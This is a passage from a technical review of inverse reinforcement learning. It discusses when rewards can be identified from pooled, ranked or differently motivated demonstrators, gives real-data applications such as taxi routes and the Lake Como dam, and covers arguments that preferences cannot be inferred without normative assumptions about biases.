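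*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) selects environments for a person who writes reward functions. Its program proposes the driving scenarios that would reveal most about what the designer really wants. These tend to be scenarios where the current reward fails, and the designer then revises it. He and Dragan tested the program with simulated designers and with robotics experts, and report that it found more difficult scenarios and sped up the design. The program learns from the reward functions people write, so it doesn't have to interpret their behavior.

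*Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) had 326 human participants choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs, in environments that an algorithm had optimized. The first tasks were used to determine which model of behavior fitted each person best, and later tasks to estimate that model's parameters. A neural network assigned each person to a model in a fraction of a second, so adapting tasks to a person during an experiment is practical. However, the experiment estimated the parameters of participants' strategies, not the reward, which is the unknown in IRL.

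*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a user study, but its learner did not choose environments to reveal more about the reward. People demonstrated actions in a grid and in a driving task until the learner determined that it had enough demonstrations. In the grid, they followed a reward that the researchers showed them. In the driving task, they wrote down their own weights for lanes, collisions and a dirt patch before they began.

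## Pooled demonstrators and records of real behavior

Most records of behavior come from settings that nobody varied on purpose. They cover many people acting in much the same environment, who differ in skill and sometimes in aims. Such a pool may reveal more about a reward than one demonstrator does, depending on how its members differ.

### Demonstrators who differ only in noise

Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward, an environment and a discount factor, and differ only in their known noise levels, λ₁ and λ₂. Applying the formula for the reward to each and setting the results equal gives

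(v₁ − v₂) − γT(v₁ − v₂) = λ₂ log π₂ − λ₁ log π₁.

The value functions appear only as a difference, so the learner can determine v₁ − v₂ but neither function alone. In the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, the two halves of the stacked matrix are identical and its rank is |S|, but identifying the reward requires a rank of 2|S| − 1. The noise levels do not affect the rank, because they multiply only the observed policies and do not enter the matrix.

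In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, a demonstrator with λ = 2 stays with probability 0.657 in state 1 and 0.463 in state 2. The learner can work out that state 1's advantage over state 2 is 0.10 larger for the demonstrator with λ = 1, but not that the advantage is 0.70 for λ = 1 and 0.60 for λ = 2. The three rewards that fitted the λ = 1 demonstrator at the start of the report all predict the λ = 2 demonstrator's choices exactly, although they predict different choices for an agent with γ = 0.

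In this world, a learner who doesn't know how noisy the second demonstrator is can work out its noise level relative to the first's, because λ times the sum of the two log-odds of staying must be the same for both agents. The sums are 1 and 0.5, so the second agent's λ is twice the first's. Pooling also reduces estimation error, because it supplies more data and a noisier agent visits states that a careful one avoids, but it doesn't remove the free number in each state.

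### Demonstrators who differ in skill

Differences in skill can add information when the best demonstrator is a strict optimizer, whose choices yield only inequalities. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can observe professionals, test drivers and young talents. They assume that the learner sees one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and knows for each weaker one a limit ξ on how far its expected total reward falls short of the best possible from any starting state.

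Every reward that fits the optimal demonstrator has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − ζ(s,a).

Here ζ(s,a) is the amount lost by taking action a once and behaving optimally afterward. It is zero for the actions the optimal demonstrator takes and can be any nonnegative number for the rest. A weaker demonstrator's shortfall is the expected discounted sum of the ζ values of its mistakes. By Theorem 3 of Poiani and colleagues, a reward fits every demonstrator exactly when it has this form and each of these sums is at most ξ from every starting state.

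Suppose that in the two-state world a weaker demonstrator always moves. Starting in state 1, it mistakenly leaves that state at every second step, so its shortfall is ζ(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = ζ/0.75, where ζ is the loss from leaving state 1 once. If the shortfall is known to be at most 2, then ζ is at most 1.5, which happens to be its true value. The optimal demonstrator's behavior alone shows only that ζ isn't negative.

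A weaker demonstrator adds no information about the reward if they copy the optimal one, or if their limit ξ is so loose that every allowed reward satisfies it. The most useful ones often choose differently from the optimal demonstrator but lose little by doing so.

Poiani and colleagues correctly conclude that weaker demonstrators can significantly shrink the set of fitting rewards, but these demonstrators add no constraint on the function V. Even a learner who knew every ζ exactly would know no more about the reward than one observing a single soft-optimal demonstrator with a known λ. The shaping terms would remain undetermined, and these terms make predictions fail when the transition law or the discount factor changes.

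The limit ξ is also hard to obtain because it is measured in units of the unknown reward. A racing team could calculate ξ from lap times if drivers cared only about lap times, but then the team would already know the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) describes a method that uses demonstrators with different levels of expertise, including non-experts. A ranking is easier to obtain than ξ, but it can't remove the shaping terms either, because rewards that differ only by a shaping term rank all policies in the same environment identically.

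The extra information from weaker demonstrators can require more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that the learner never needs fewer samples than it would with the optimal demonstrator alone, and it may need many more if the weaker demonstrators rarely take some of their actions.

A demonstrator's skill can also change during observation. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles et al. (2020) found in some small examples that a demonstrator who is still learning reveals more about their preferences than one who is noisy but has stopped learning. This is probably because a learning demonstrator acts on changing beliefs about the environment, which has much the same effect as changing the environment. Inferring the preferences requires a good model of how the demonstrator learns, because a wrong one can make the inference worse.

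### When demonstrators want different things

All the theorems about several demonstrators assume a shared reward. Suppose that half of a town's commuters value the bus 3 more than cycling and the other half are indifferent. With λ = 1 and no effects on later days, 73% of trips are by bus. A learner who treats everyone as one soft-optimal commuter infers that the bus is worth 0.98 more than cycling, although the average difference is 1.5. If a fare increase lowers the value of the bus by 2, the learner predicts that the bus's share of trips will fall to 26%, but the share falls only to 43%, because half of the commuters still prefer the bus.

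*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies a milder kind of disagreement, in which each teacher behaves optimally for their own random perturbation of one underlying reward. The motivation is to align an AI system with the values of a whole society. Two standard IRL methods, run on all the teachers' records together, produce a policy about as good as copying a teacher picked at random. The gap between this policy and the best one depends on the size of the perturbations and, in the worst case, grows in proportion to the number of reward features.

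Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that no method can always do better, even with infinitely many teachers. Their example has one state and three actions. The best action scores moderately on two features, while each of the other two is strong on one feature and weak on the other. Teachers whose rewards lean toward one feature choose the action that is strong on it. They choose the numbers so that each action is optimal for exactly a third of the teachers. A different underlying reward makes another action best but still splits the teachers into equal thirds, so no record of the teachers' choices can distinguish the two rewards.

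The proof keeps the environment fixed, but varying it slightly would help. If the learner could remove the third action and the perturbations were symmetric, more than half of the teachers would choose whichever of the remaining two actions was better under the underlying reward.

Other methods let the rewards differ and estimate the differences. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward, drawn from a common distribution that the learner also estimates. One person's record therefore helps the learner estimate another's reward, even though the two may differ. In simulations with a single 50-step demonstration per task, this model improved as the number of tasks grew, while a model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse.

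The alternative is to sort demonstrations into groups and infer one reward for each. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, start with random rewards for a chosen number of groups and repeat two steps:

1. For each recorded run, they calculate the probability that it belongs to each group, given the groups' current rewards.
2. For each group, they infer a new reward from all the runs, weighted by these probabilities.

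They tested this on 12 runs through a small grid with puddles. Five runs came from an agent that avoided puddles and seven from one that ignored them. They allowed five groups, and the method found two distinct policies, which the other three groups duplicated. Either agent could have produced one of the runs, and the method gave that run a 0.3 probability of coming from the agent that avoided puddles.

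In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, from avoiding every collision to hitting every car. Given a new run in one of these styles, the learner earned more under that style's reward when it grouped the earlier runs than when it pooled them all or ignored them. The groups depend partly on where the search begins. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proposes starting from a quick clustering of the runs by their features.

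In these tests, the method succeeded if it recovered styles that the researchers had defined. With real people, a group may reflect something other than a shared reward. Someone who discounts the future heavily can look like someone with different aims, so the method would put that person in a separate group. Conversely, two people in different environments can have different rewards and still fit a common one, as in the example with two slipping environments.

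### Taxi drivers, motorists, Twitter users and a dam

Ordinary records may still contain variation. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that different cars, locations or times of day already amount to different environments. In an early example from 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to GPS records from taxi drivers and reproduced their route choices. Each trip has its own destination, so the same preferences about roads show up in many tasks.

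Even so, we learn less about the reward from new destinations than from new transition laws. Suppose that a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards, with no discounting. Adding a fixed reward for every meter a road descends, and subtracting the same amount for every meter it climbs, leaves the route probabilities unchanged for every destination, because all routes between two places have the same net descent. This is potential-based shaping with height as the potential. It doesn't affect predictions of how drivers will reach a given place, even if the city builds new roads, but it would affect predictions of where they choose to go.

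Three later applications use Σ-GIRL, an algorithm that Ramponi and colleagues introduced in 2020. It needs only recorded behavior, not a model of the environment. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The algorithm first fits a policy that copies the demonstrator, then looks for weights under which no small change to that policy would increase the total reward.

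**Highway driving.** Ten people drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for 5.5 hours in total. The reward had three features, which penalized leaving a free right lane unused, changing lanes, and being close to the car ahead. The analysts sorted the drivers into four groups. Three drivers kept right except to overtake, five cared mainly about speed, and the other two each formed a group of their own. A simple clustering of the drivers' average feature values, without inferred rewards, mixed the three drivers who kept right with two of those who favored speed.

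The analysts had no true rewards to compare with, so they checked the groups indirectly. Under each group's reward, its members scored higher than the other drivers. This is encouraging but expected, because the method fits each reward to the group's members. A policy copied from one driver often predicted others in the same group poorly. The analysts take this as evidence that copying generalizes badly, but it would also happen if the members wanted different things. A new policy trained on each group's reward usually scored best, but in one group it scored worst, which the analysts attribute to a training failure.

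**Retweets.** The second application covers 14 Twitter accounts and the 5,745 accounts they followed, with 468,304 tweets from November 2018 to January 2019. There is no record of which tweets each user saw, so the analysts assumed that a user sees any tweet from a followed account with probability 0.01. The inferred reward depends on this guess, because ignoring a tweet reveals a preference only if the user saw it. One of the three groups the algorithm found tended to retweet popular posts and followed few accounts. Its members were mostly companies, bots and other commercial users. The algorithm was not given this information, so the match is some independent support for the grouping, though not for the reward weights.

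**Lake Como.** The longest record covers the dam that regulates Lake Como in northern Italy, with daily lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010. Storing water helps farmers downstream in summer but raises the risk of floods in the city of Como. Using one set of weights for all 65 years, the algorithm assigned weights of 0.47 to flood control, 0.34 to water demand and 0.19 to drought. A separate comparison also found that the operators favored flood control over water supply, and that their record came close to the best achievable trade-offs.

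The analysts then let the weights change over time. Using two periods instead of one improved the fit considerably, and they settled on five.

| Period | Inferred priorities | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1949 and 1950–1959 | Mainly flood control | The dam had just opened |
| 1960–1988 | Water demand 0.47, flood control 0.33 | A long stable period |
| 1989–2002 | Flood control 0.94 | The highest flood on record came in 1987 |
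| 2003–2010 | Drought 0.59, water demand 0.41 | Extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006 |

The weights follow the history closely, but this does not establish that preferences changed. An operator who concluded from the 1987 flood that floods were twice as likely would behave much like one who had come to care twice as much about avoiding them. The analysts interpret the first two periods as years in which the operators were still learning to run the dam, so at least part of the reported change in aims may be a change in knowledge. They add that the results depend heavily on the choice of features, and that they needed expert knowledge to decide on five periods.

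### Why good predictions are not enough

The analysts could not check the reward directly in any of these cases. Instead, analysts usually test how well a method predicts behavior that the learner hasn't seen, but this cannot distinguish rewards that fit equally well. Rawat and Rust's trivial estimator, log π, predicts new choices in the same environment as well as the true reward does. A method can also predict well without any reward. In the 2026 tests by Kim, Jeong and colleagues on pedestrians and drivers, the model that only copied behavior was the most accurate.

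A stricter test would hold out a whole environment instead of some of the episodes. At Lake Como, for example, a learner could infer the reward from the wetter decades and predict the releases in the dry years. Poor predictions would show that something in the model was wrong. If the predictions were accurate, the remaining errors in the reward would not matter under the new conditions, which is often all a forecaster needs. The results on generalization show that this still wouldn't identify the reward.

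### People who are not optimal in any known way

A deeper objection is that every method so far assumes a rule that turns rewards into choices, such as strict or soft optimization. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule the planner and ask what a learner can infer if it knows neither the planner nor the reward. By their first theorem, any behavior is compatible with any reward, because some planner produces that behavior whatever the reward is.

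Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. A person's behavior fits all of the following:

- a person who wants nothing and acts purely from habit
- a person who looks only one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take
- a person who gets a reward of −1 for each of those actions and always does what they like least

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations would not exclude these absurd ones, because they are among the simplest. A description of a person's real planner and reward must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and the habit explanation needs hardly more than that. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the opposite of the true reward is about as simple as the true one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since the length of a description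 depends on the language, and an artificial language could make the true explanation the shortest. The practical risk is still large, because if any reward is possible, then for every policy a learner might adopt there is a reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help. In their examples, it can rule out some explanations but not others. If the reward has to be the same in every environment, the one-step explanation fails as soon as the person acts differently in a second one, because its reward favors the old actions and a person who never looks ahead has no reason to change. The explanation with rewards of −1 is the same explanation with the signs reversed, so it fails too. Reversing the signs of the person's real planner and real reward, however, still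 fits however much the environments vary, because a person who minimizes the negative of a reward behaves in every environment like one who maximizes the reward. The habit explanation also still fits, since it can treat the person's entire way of deciding, including their preferences, as habit.

Variation is more useful if the learner can assume the general form of the bias. In the two-state world, where "stay" slips with probability q, suppose the demonstrator believes slips are only half as likely as they are. A learner who assumes accurate beliefs and observes q = 0 and q = 0.5 finds a reward that fits both policies exactly. This reward is 0.70 for staying in state 1, −0.45 for leaving it, −0.15 for staying in state 2 and 0 for leaving it. The true values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the learner has mistaken the demonstrator's error about slips for preferences.

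A third environment reveals the mistake. With q = 0 and q = 0.9, the same calculation gives a reward of −0.40 for leaving state 1 instead of −0.45, so no single reward fits all three policies. If the learner knows that the demonstrator multiplies every slip probability by some fixed factor, it can calculate that the factor is 0.5 and recover the true reward. The test by Yao and colleagues with three exact demonstrators of unknown patience worked the same way. In both cases the learner knew the form of the unknown quantity. The policies would also have to be precise enough to distinguish −0.40 from −0.45.

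Some biases can't be separated from preferences in this way. Suppose a person tends to stay put, and this adds the same amount to the appeal of "stay" everywhere. The tendency acts exactly like a reward for staying, in every environment and under every discount factor. The learner can measure the size of this effect but can't determine whether the person values staying or fails to leave when they would like to.

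Another approach is to measure the bias where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis in which the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the server's choices reveal the server's beliefs about the chances of each outcome. A learner could use such an estimate in tasks with an unknown reward, if people make the same errors in both.

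That condition is an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot come from observation alone. They note that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree on these judgments, which suggests that people already share many such assumptions. A learner would need them built in before it could classify the tendency to stay put as a bias or a preference.
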